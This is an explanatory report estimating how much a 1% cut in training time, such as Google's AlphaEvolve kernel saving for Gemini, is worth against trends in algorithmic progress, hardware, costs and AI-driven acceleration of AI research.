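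The highest estimates are for how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls, which Scher (2025) calls catch-up progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, sorted recent models by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each level of performance, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute was falling.

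The median rate across levels was 16 times a year. Scher's average, weighted toward the levels he considered most informative, was 57, which he rounded to 60. Individual rates ranged from 2.1 to about 30,000 times a year. This method can produce absurd results over short periods. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly reduction continued for a year, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million.

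In the comments on the post, a critic argued that the results depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic's other objections are harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and reasoning models, which generate a long chain of thought before they answer, need less training for a given score but cost more to run.

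Even so, the two made similar forecasts. Scher expected a rate of about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The critic's forecast for one level of performance implied about 13 times.

Catch-up progress is a poor comparison for a saving in Gemini's training. A developer that is catching up can train its model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the original, and distillation only works once a stronger model exists. Google trains some of the most capable models itself, so the lower rates are more relevant to it.

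### Better data

Even the lower rates seem too high for changes in algorithms alone. Ho points out that about six years separate OpenAI's GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

One explanation, which Millidge defends in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), is that much of the progress came from data. Developers once trained models on lightly filtered web pages. They now carefully select and rewrite text, generate more with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they want a model to perform. They also spend billions of dollars on data. Millidge thinks algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, for example through DeepSeek's more compact form of attention and a new training procedure called Muon.

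Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, picked a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

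Those figures equal annual gains of 1.51 times for data and 1.24 times for recipes. When Patel and Han changed both together, the gain was only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Multiplying the separate six-year gains of 12 and 3.7 would give about 44, so the two kinds of improvement partly overlap.

The experiment's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, while pretraining Beam took over 300,000 times as many. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They left out text generated by other models and covered only publicly known methods. They also argue that many new designs are valuable mainly because they make very large runs possible, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs. The experiment is good evidence that data matters a great deal, but 1.57 is probably too low for a frontier laboratory.

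### Gains that grow with scale

The other explanation is that a few changes to algorithms became more valuable as developers used more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the scale of 2023 models, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352.

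The second change was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, known as the Chinchilla rule after a DeepMind model. At the same scale, it reduced the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7. All the other changes in the reconstruction contributed only a factor of 2.6. Together with the first change, these give a total improvement of about 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 2.1 per year. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally.

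On this view, part of what looks like steady invention comes from buying more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a researcher who compares every new model with an LSTM. The researcher sees the gap widen each year and may conclude that people keep finding better algorithms, when the transformer's advantage is simply growing with scale. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold.

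The evidence for this explanation has gaps too. Ho notes that the experiments used fewer than 10¹⁸ operations but the conclusions extend to 10²³, a hundred thousand times as many. He also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale. He thinks both explanations are important but isn't sure that they add up to the measured rates.

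### Chips and training compute

Hardware improves more slowly than algorithms, according to most of these estimates. Gundlach and colleagues measure hardware progress by Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. That is a factor of 32 over ten years, or 1.4 a year. Moore's law is only a stand-in for price-performance, which also depends on what manufacturers charge.

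A single generation of chips can bring a much larger jump. In April 2026, Vahdat announced in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that a pod, or full group, of Google's new training chips would have nearly three times the computing performance of the previous generation. Techzine's *Google presents TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips; splits training and inference* (2026) gives the peak speed as 121 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second), up from 42.5 a year earlier.

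Few training runs will become three times as fast, though. According to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*, the 121-exaflop figure is for 4-bit numbers, which are less precise than those developers normally use for most of training. Each chip also moves data to and from its main memory 11.5% more slowly than its predecessor. Calculating price-performance would require the pod's cost as well as its speed.

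Training compute for notable models has grown faster than hardware has improved, at 4.1 times a year by the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. If chips improve by 1.4 times a year, the remaining factor of about 2.9 must come mostly from using more chips and running them for longer. In 2024, Ho and colleagues attributed slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute since 2014 to physical compute and the rest to better algorithms.

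### Converting a saving into days

A yearly rate makes it possible to express any saving as a number of days of progress. If a trend multiplies efficiency by *g* each year, then after *t* days it has multiplied it by *g*^(*t*/365). A 1% cut in training time lets the same chips do 1/0.99 times as much work per day. Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives

days = 365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln(*g*).

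For *g* = 3, this is 365 × 0.01005 / 1.0986 = 3.3 days. For a doubling in speed, ln(2) replaces ln(1/0.99).

| Trend | Yearly factor | Days equal to a 1% cut | Days equal to a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, by Moore's law | 1.4 | 11 | 730 |
| Small models, recipes and data (Patel and Han) | 1.57 | 8.1 | 561 |
| Algorithmic efficiency (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1 | 4.9 | 341 |
| Algorithmic efficiency (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 3 | 3.3 | 230 |
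| Training compute of notable models | 4.1 | 2.6 | 179 |
| Algorithmic efficiency (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 6 | 2.0 | 141 |
| Anson Ho's best guess, with post-training | 10 | 1.6 | 110 |
| Catch-up progress, median (Scher) | 16 | 1.3 | 91 |
| Catch-up progress, weighted average (Scher) | 60 | 0.9 | 62 |

The table gives single figures for very uncertain rates. With the updated interval for the 2024 estimate, 1.5 to 64 times a year, a 1% cut equals between 0.9 and 9 days of ordinary progress. Google's figure is also uncertain. A saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would equal between 1.7 and 5 days at a rate of 3. The conversion also stops working as the rate approaches 1, the bottom of the range for the 2025 estimate, because at a rate of 1 no amount of waiting would bring the same gain.

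The 3.3 days are how much ordinary algorithmic progress a developer without the faster kernel would need to get the same effective compute from the same chips in the same time. They don't measure how much earlier a model comes out. A 1% cut shortens a 100-day training run by one day. The gain happens only once, so a developer with the kernel stays 3.3 days ahead of where it would have been, and the lead grows only if it finds further savings.

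Matching a year of threefold progress would take about 109 successive cuts, each saving 1% of what remained, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 109 times is about a third. That is one cut every 3.3 days. Matching a year of sixfold progress would take about 178 cuts.

Faster code alone can make a training run at 40% utilisation at most 2.5 times as fast, which is less than a year of ordinary progress. The full 2.5-fold speedup would be worth about ten months if ordinary progress is threefold a year, or six months if it is sixfold.

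The 1% can also be compared with everything that makes models better, including extra compute. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the capability of the leading models rises by about 0.55 units a year. If Google used its saving for more training, the extra 1% of compute would add 0.168 × 0.01005, or about 0.0017 units. The leading models improve by that much in 1.1 days. This calculation doesn't require splitting progress between compute and algorithms, but it still relies on the uncertain value of *k*.

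### What a doubling is worth

By the same formula, doubling training speed equals about 230 days of progress at a rate of 3 times a year, or 69 successive 1% cuts in training time. Klarna's doubling looks very large by this measure, but the conversion holds only for the training pipeline that Klarna improved.

The rate of 3 times a year is for language models. Klarna hasn't said how fast models like its own normally become more efficient, so the number of days of progress it gained in its own field is unknown. The doubling also doesn't bring the best language models forward by 230 days, because their developers don't use Klarna's code and apparently already had most of the same techniques.

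A company that adopts techniques already in use elsewhere is catching up, so the higher rates are more relevant. At 16 times a year, a doubling equals about three months of progress. But the 16-fold figure also comes from language models, and it measures how much computation a model needs rather than how fast a pipeline runs.

### Speed and algorithmic efficiency

The comparison for Gemini has the same mismatch. Both kinds of gain raise effective compute, so their sizes can be compared, but Google's 1% is in addition to the threefold yearly improvement, not part of it.

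Gains in utilisation can be mistaken for algorithmic progress. For some models, researchers have to assume a utilisation when they estimate training compute. If the developer's actual utilisation was higher, the estimate will be too low and the model's algorithms will seem more efficient than they are. An error of 1% would be too small to detect given the other uncertainties.

Hardware progress is a closer comparison in one respect, because faster kernels and chips with better price-performance both get more computing out of each dollar spent on chips. Google's saving is worth about 11 days of progress at the pace of Moore's law, more than three times as long as the comparison with algorithms suggests.

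If most of the measured progress comes from better data and larger runs, then algorithms in the narrow sense improve much more slowly than a factor of 3 a year. The recipes in Patel and Han's experiment improved by a factor of 1.24 a year, which makes a 1% cut equal to 17 days of progress. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the changes that help equally at every scale together give a factor of 2.6 over 11 years, or about 1.09 a year. At that rate, a 1% cut equals about six weeks of progress.

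These low rates come from small experiments and leave out a lot, including the transformer itself in the second case. They are useful mainly because a search for faster kernels is an alternative to this kind of engineering, whereas no kernel could have replaced better data or a hundred times more compute. The faster rates that include everything are more appropriate for forecasting how good the next model will be.

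### Single improvements made by people

These trends combine the work of a whole field, so almost any single result looks small beside them. It is fairer to compare Google's 1% with other single improvements. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) quotes Amodei as saying that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get the same result with less compute. The small ones reduce compute by a factor of about 1.2, the medium-sized ones by about 2, and the rare large ones by about 10. Even a small one saves as much compute as 18 successive cuts of 1%.

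Experiments have found gains of similar size. When Gundlach and colleagues tested individual changes to a small transformer, most reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of less than 1.5, and none of the standard components reached 2. Some changes, such as switching between common schedules for the learning rate (how much each step changes the model), made almost no difference. Josephson and colleagues combined three changes in a model with 165 million parameters: a way of keeping numbers in a stable range, a better way of representing word order, and FlashAttention. Together these reduced compute by a factor of about 3.5, or roughly 1.5 each.

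The table also includes two speedups from Reflection's work on Beam, which resemble Google's more than the algorithmic changes do.

| Improvement | Reported gain | Equivalent number of 1% cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Google's tiling rule, found by AlphaEvolve | 1% less training time | 1 |
| Faster normalisation kernel for Beam | 10% less time per step | 10 |
| Fault detection and other fixes for Beam | 21% less time for the same progress | 23 |
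| "Small" discovery at a frontier company | 1.2 times less compute | 18 |
| Mixture-of-experts design | About 2 times less compute | 69 |
| Chinchilla rule (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 2 to 4 times less compute | 69–138 |
| Transformer (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | About 7 times less compute | 196 |
| Early reasoning models | About 10 times less compute on some benchmarks | 229 |

Google's tiling rule produced by far the smallest gain. Comparing it with Beam's normalisation kernel is perhaps the most informative, because both sped up training by changing one kernel's code or settings. However, Beam was running at about half the utilisation of a well-tuned dense model, so there was more lost time to recover. Reasoning models are the least comparable, since they need more compute every time someone uses them.

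Multiplying individual gains can overstate their combined effect. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the separate savings multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes saved a factor of only 7.9. The estimate for the transformer is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

The table is also biased toward large gains, because people publish and remember their largest successes. Laboratories presumably make many changes that save 1% or less and never write papers about them. Tao and colleagues turned down a 1% gain because of the complexity it would have added. Google's 1% became well known because of how the company found it, so it may be an ordinary result for a kernel engineer even though it is far below the typical published gain.

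The gains can also be compared by the effort behind them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 researchers and engineers together produce a threefold improvement in a year. That is equivalent to about 109 successive cuts of 1%, or one for every nine person-years of work. Google says that AlphaEvolve found its rule in days. The average is misleading, though, because a few discoveries like the transformer account for so much of the total, and most people's work leads to no measurable saving. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the researchers' compute and the work of the engineers who built AlphaEvolve.

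## Has optimisation sped up since these systems appeared?

In August 2026, researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared seven public records of better algorithms and found no obvious change of pace in any of them. Anthropic's models, however, appear to be improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and AI is probably the main reason. But Anthropic uses AI for most of its research work, and it hasn't published how much of the speedup comes from searching for better algorithms.

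### Seven long-running records

If algorithm-discovery systems mattered a great deal, records that people have been breaking for years should now be falling faster. Cunningham and Rush (2026), in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, tested this by looking for a change of slope in each series of records. They took January 2026 as the point from which AI's effects might show. This method captures the effect of AI even when contestants don't disclose using it. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain despite their checks.

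Two of the series measure how long a model takes to train. In the nanoGPT speedrun, the contest whose records AI agents struggled to reproduce in 2025, training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Contestants credited AI in five contributions, which together account for a fairly small share of the progress. Records hardly moved from January to August 2025 but have fallen regularly since September, four months after Google announced AlphaEvolve. Cunningham and Rush think contestants may have used AI without saying so, but the records would look much the same if progress had simply returned to normal after eight slow months.

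The other training contest uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. Contestants train a model to classify 94% of the test images correctly, in as little time as possible on one Nvidia A100 chip. A system built by the company Hiverge cut the record from 2.59 seconds to 2.0, a reduction of about 23%. Someone has since claimed 1.828 seconds with the help of Anthropic's Claude Fable, but the claim has not been officially acknowledged, and the method may exploit a loophole in the rules. Neither improvement is unusually large compared with earlier ones in the contest.

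Two more series concern mixed-integer programming, finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send on each route. The first comes from the company behind the Gurobi solver, which runs each new version on the same machine and the same problems, so faster hardware can't explain the gains. Its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025 brought gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%. All four came out before January 2026, so the series doesn't yet cover any change after that date. The second comes from MIPLIB, a public library of such problems whose maintainers publish better solutions as people submit them. The largest waves of improvements came in late 2019 and early 2020.

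The series for Stockfish, a chess program, is probably the most reliable of the seven because it has the most data points. An outside tester runs 20,000 games between each development version and the same older version, on one machine. Between 2013 and 2026, Stockfish gained about 675 points on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess, or around 50 points a year, with no sign of acceleration. The Hutter Prize, for compressing a one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia, has too few records to show whether progress has sped up, and its leaderboard hasn't changed since October 2023.

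The last series follows the best proven upper bound on the matrix-multiplication exponent. The bound fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. Cunningham and Rush end the series in 2024 and describe every step as a human proof. They leave out the 2026 record, which Dupont and colleagues set with AlphaEvolve's help. That record lowered the bound by 0.00016, less than half the average of the previous six steps, so including it wouldn't change the trend.

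| Series | What improves | Contributions that credit AI | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model | Five | Unclear |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier | One record and one unacknowledged claim | Unclear |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial solver | None | None |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to hard problems | None stated | None |
| Stockfish | Playing strength on fixed hardware | One patch that made the program 0.6% faster | None |
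| Hutter Prize | Size of a compressed file | None | Too few records |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | Proven upper bound | None up to 2024 | None |

### Mathematics and software flaws

The same method does detect an acceleration in other fields. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 security flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. For the download tool cURL, the number rose from 9 to 36 in less than six months. Many of these flaws are minor, and the number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited has grown much more slowly.

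In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush find that discovery has probably sped up but have trouble measuring it. Researchers posted 743 new combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July 2026, up from 377 in January, but a count of papers is a poor measure of their value. Lists of famous open problems are a better guide to importance, although most have too few solutions to show a trend. Mathematicians solved three listed problems, or parts of them, with AI in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude Fable helped to disprove in three or more dimensions. The longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős shows a clearer rise in solutions, but the solution dates are unreliable and the rate had already risen in 2024 for unknown reasons.

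Cunningham and Rush also collected data on mathematical bounds, the kind of record AlphaEvolve often improves, but didn't understand them well enough to draw a conclusion.

Cunningham and Rush had expected optimisation to speed up too. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that a simple model had beaten the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. Cunningham and Rush call the lack of a wider effect a puzzle. They suggest that people may have spent far more money using AI to look for security flaws than on optimisation, or that AI may be better suited to finding security flaws.

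Another explanation is that gains are smaller where experts have already worked hard on the code, as in the tests of AI-written kernels. Most of these seven series come from contests or products where skilled people have been making improvements for years. A researcher who chooses a new problem can find an easier target than the nanoGPT record or Stockfish, so five successes out of five on new problems are consistent with little change in the old ones.

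### What the records can miss

The seven series wouldn't show Google's faster tiling rule, because the kernel is private. They also wouldn't show a gain that OpenAI announced for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran part of the work that made its own text generation over 15% more efficient. Companies may be making many such discoveries without disclosing them. They may also keep their best tools from contestants. Anthropic, for example, limits how much Claude Fable 5 helps outsiders with frontier model development, including the software for training on many chips.

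New tools also had little time to spread before the series end. AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google Cloud customers only in July 2026, a month before Cunningham and Rush published their findings. People could use open-source imitations earlier, but they had to write an evaluator and learn which settings work.

Some of the problems may be close to their limits. The matrix-multiplication exponent can't fall below 2, because a program must produce all *n*² entries of the result, and progress on lowering it had become very slow long before AI could help. As a record becomes harder to break, a growing contribution from AI can make up for slower human progress and leave the overall pace steady. A test that looks only for a change of slope can't distinguish this from AI contributing nothing.

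Small gains also don't show up in this kind of data. If the nanoGPT record improves 2.5-fold a year, a 1% saving in training time equals about four days of progress. The flat trends are therefore decent evidence against large and frequent gains in public contests, but almost no evidence for or against occasional gains of 1%.

### The faster rise that began in 2024

Broader measures of AI progress show an acceleration, but it began too early to be a response to AlphaEvolve's release. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Google announced AlphaEvolve 13 months after that change but had used it internally before the announcement, so the date alone doesn't rule out some contribution. However, a 1% saving in training time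 is far too small to explain a near doubling in the rate of improvement.

Reasoning models are a more plausible cause. Epoch AI notes that the faster rise roughly coincides with their arrival and with more reinforcement learning at the leading companies. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. A straight line is inconsistent with a large second acceleration after AlphaEvolve's announcement.

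The newest record score may be the start of a speed-up. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026. The scale sets GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so the best score has risen 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. One unusually strong model could also account for the faster rise.

### Anthropic's twofold yardstick

Anthropic's safety policy has its own test for whether AI is speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version as setting two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

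The second condition matters because progress can speed up for other reasons. Anthropic's index, a version of Epoch AI's, had already started rising faster with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Overview*, an online summary of that model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), puts the acceleration at 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on where the new trend starts. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers. In July, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

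The estimates have risen since. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, which did not establish a doubling. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia reads METR's chart as showing an increase from about 15 points a year to about 29. METR's estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and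 tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The 1.4 figure could be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has since caught up, but it could be too low if those rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

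Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes two further doubts that METR itself raises. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Differences between the indexes might also help explain why Epoch AI's shows less of an acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and multi-step tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end.

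Anthropic now says it has met its own threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a prospectus amendment of 10 November in which the company bases this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. METR's estimate is the better evidence of what has already happened, even though Anthropic invited the investigation and controlled what METR could publish.

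### Separating out algorithm discovery

Neither Anthropic's index nor Epoch AI's can show what algorithm-discovery systems contributed, because a benchmark score rises in the same way whether a developer finds a better training method, buys better data, runs more experiments or writes code faster. METR's 80% covers all the ways AI helps with research. Most of it came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, which weakly suggests that unattended searches like AlphaEvolve's were not the main cause. However, a search that a researcher sets up could also count as assistance.

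Anthropic may know more than is public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing exactly what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster.

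OpenAI's figures have a similar problem. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as the company's researchers made more use of the coding agent Codex. But OpenAI points out that its computing capacity has also grown a great deal since 2025, which lets each researcher run more experiments even without better tools.

A rough calculation shows that faster code alone could not have doubled the pace of progress for a year. By the earlier estimate, using a 1% saving for extra training is worth about 1.1 days of progress by the leading models. Doubling the pace for a year adds 365 days of progress, which would take about 330 savings of that size, but a training run at 40% utilisation would reach its chips' peak speed after 91. If algorithm-discovery systems did cause much of Anthropic's acceleration, they must have found better ways to train models, not just faster kernels.

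## Could gains of this size change the pace of AI or who leads?

A 1% cut in training time would have saved about $5 million on one frontier training run in 2025, and would shorten a long run by one to three days. Neither saving is large enough to change the pace of AI or decide which company leads. Saving engineers' time could matter more, especially when a company moves to new chips. Feedback could matter most, because a better model may find the next improvement sooner. Rough estimates suggest this feedback is too weak to keep AI progress accelerating without extra people or chips, though it seems to be getting stronger.

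### What 1% is worth in money

Google hasn't published what it costs to train Gemini, so other companies' spending has to serve as a guide. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million chip-hours to train Grok 4, at a cost of about $490 million. A 1% reduction would have saved about 2.5 million chip-hours, or $4.9 million. Epoch's estimate relies on often vague public statements by xAI, so the true figure could be quite different.

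Developers use most of their research computing for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs behind its released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. If a faster kernel had cut the cost of only the final runs by 1%, OpenAI would have saved about $5 million, or 0.1% of its research computing budget. If it had cut the cost of all research computing by 1%, OpenAI would have saved about $50 million.

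Budgets have grown since then. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026 on training, research and its own use of Claude.

| Spending | Amount | 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, training Grok 4 | $490 million | $4.9 million |
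| OpenAI, final training runs, 2024 | $500 million | $5 million |
| OpenAI, all research computing, 2024 | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Anthropic, training models, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $41 million |
| Anthropic, training, research and internal use, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion | $59 million |

The last row overstates the saving from faster training code, because such code wouldn't make it cheaper for Anthropic's staff to use Claude. But freed chips can be worth more than they cost. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it has, and it treats its chips as one pool for every purpose. In the first half of 2026 it earned about $6.80 for every dollar it spent serving customers. At that rate, $59 million of freed computing could bring in about $400 million, though this is optimistic because the next customers may pay less than the average one.

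A saving of this size is clearly worth having, because the search that finds it probably costs far less. But the saving hardly changes what a developer can afford. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold each year. At that pace, its spending rises by 1% about every two and a half days.

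### A lead of a few days

A 100-day training run that takes 1% less time finishes one day sooner. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and could reach nine months around 2027. At that length, a 1% saving would be 2.7 days. Runs longer than nine months probably don't make economic sense, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods.

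Delays can easily outweigh that saving. A 1% saving would have cut about five hours from Beam's pretraining, but Reflection lost about five days to interruptions and other uses of the cluster. Companies can also lose leads much longer than a few days. In his newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho cites DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute.

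A developer could instead keep the run the same length and use the saving to train a slightly better model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, uses an estimate that implies each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. An extra 1% of compute would add about 0.065 points, or about a fifteenth of the one-point increase from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8.

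AI companies differ in computing power by far more than 1%. Epoch AI judges that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in computing power in 2025. OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A company that falls 1% behind can also rent more capacity, as Anthropic and Google both do from SpaceX.

Small gains could still decide who leads if one company found them often and its rivals didn't. If ordinary algorithmic progress is threefold a year, a developer that cut its training time by 1% every month would gain the equivalent of 40 days of that progress in a year. With one such cut every week, it would gain nearly six months. But a run that starts at 40% utilisation reaches its chips' peak speed after 91 cuts, so the weekly pace couldn't last two years. Google has published only one saving of this kind for Gemini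 since May 2025. Its rivals' engineers are presumably finding savings too, and they have access to similar tools.

### Engineers' time and new chips

Google says that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from months to days. Whether this saves a company more than the 1% cut in training time depends on how much it spends on staff and how many kernels it needs.

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing a frontier model and research staff 29–49%. Saving 1% of the hardware cost is therefore worth as much as saving about 1% to 2.3% of the staff cost, or the work of about 10 to 23 people at a company with 1,000 researchers and engineers. If automating one kernel saves one engineer three months, the company would have to automate about 40 to 90 kernels a year to save as much.

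Meta needs that many kernels because it runs hundreds of operations on three makes of chip, but a developer that uses a few kinds of chip and a small set of models may need fewer. The comparison may also undervalue the time saved. Few engineers can write fast kernels, and one who no longer has to tune tile sizes might find an improvement much larger than 1%.

The benefit could be larger when a company installs new chips. Suppose a new chip runs at 30% utilisation until engineers have tuned its kernels, and at 40% afterwards. If tuning takes six months, the chip averages 35% over its first year. If it takes one month, the average is 39%, and the chip does 12% more work that year. That equals the gain from about 11 successive cuts of 1%.

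These figures are only an illustration, and no one seems to have published a measurement of how long new chips run below their potential. But slow tuning is a real problem. Meta plans a new MTIA chip about every six months, so a chip that took six months to tune would reach full speed only as the next one arrived.

The gain would be smaller if engineers started work on kernels before the chips arrived, or if faulty machines or a poor network slowed the new cluster. The advantage also ends once a rival has tuned its own chips. Even so, faster tuning seems more likely than the 1% to give a company a noticeable advantage, because every training run on the new chips would benefit from it at once.

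### When one gain leads to the next

A faster training run can produce a better model, which may then find the next speedup. Suppose each gain leads to another gain 1% as large. A first gain of 1% brings a second of 0.01%, then a third of 0.0001%, and so on. The total is

1% × (1 + 0.01 + 0.01² + …) = 1% / (1 − 0.01) = 1.01%.

So feedback this weak adds almost nothing. If each gain leads to another *q* times as large, and *q* is less than 1, the total is the first gain divided by (1 − *q*). The original 1% becomes 2% at *q* = 0.5 and 10% at *q* = 0.9. If *q* is 1 or more, the later gains don't shrink, and the total grows without limit.

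Cunningham and his co-authors give a more general version of this condition. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency. If a 1% rise in *A* makes the amount researchers add to it each year 1% larger, *A* keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If the yearly addition grows by less than 1%, progress slows unless the company adds researchers or chips. If it grows by more than 1%, progress speeds up even if the company adds neither, which Cunningham and his co-authors call self-sustaining acceleration.

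Two effects determine which case applies. The first is that past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, they seem to have made new ones harder to find, and steady progress has needed more and more research. The second, which AI adds, is that better algorithms produce more capable models, which can help with research. Acceleration sustains itself only if the two effects add up to more than 1.

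AI that could do all the work of AI researchers would not guarantee runaway progress, because even a huge number of automated researchers could make slower and slower progress if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good took the opposite view in 1965, arguing that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that this would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

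### Forethought's model of AI research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how likely that slowdown is, assuming that AI systems do all research on AI software and the number of chips stays fixed. "Software" covers training methods, data and the tools around a model as well as ordinary code.

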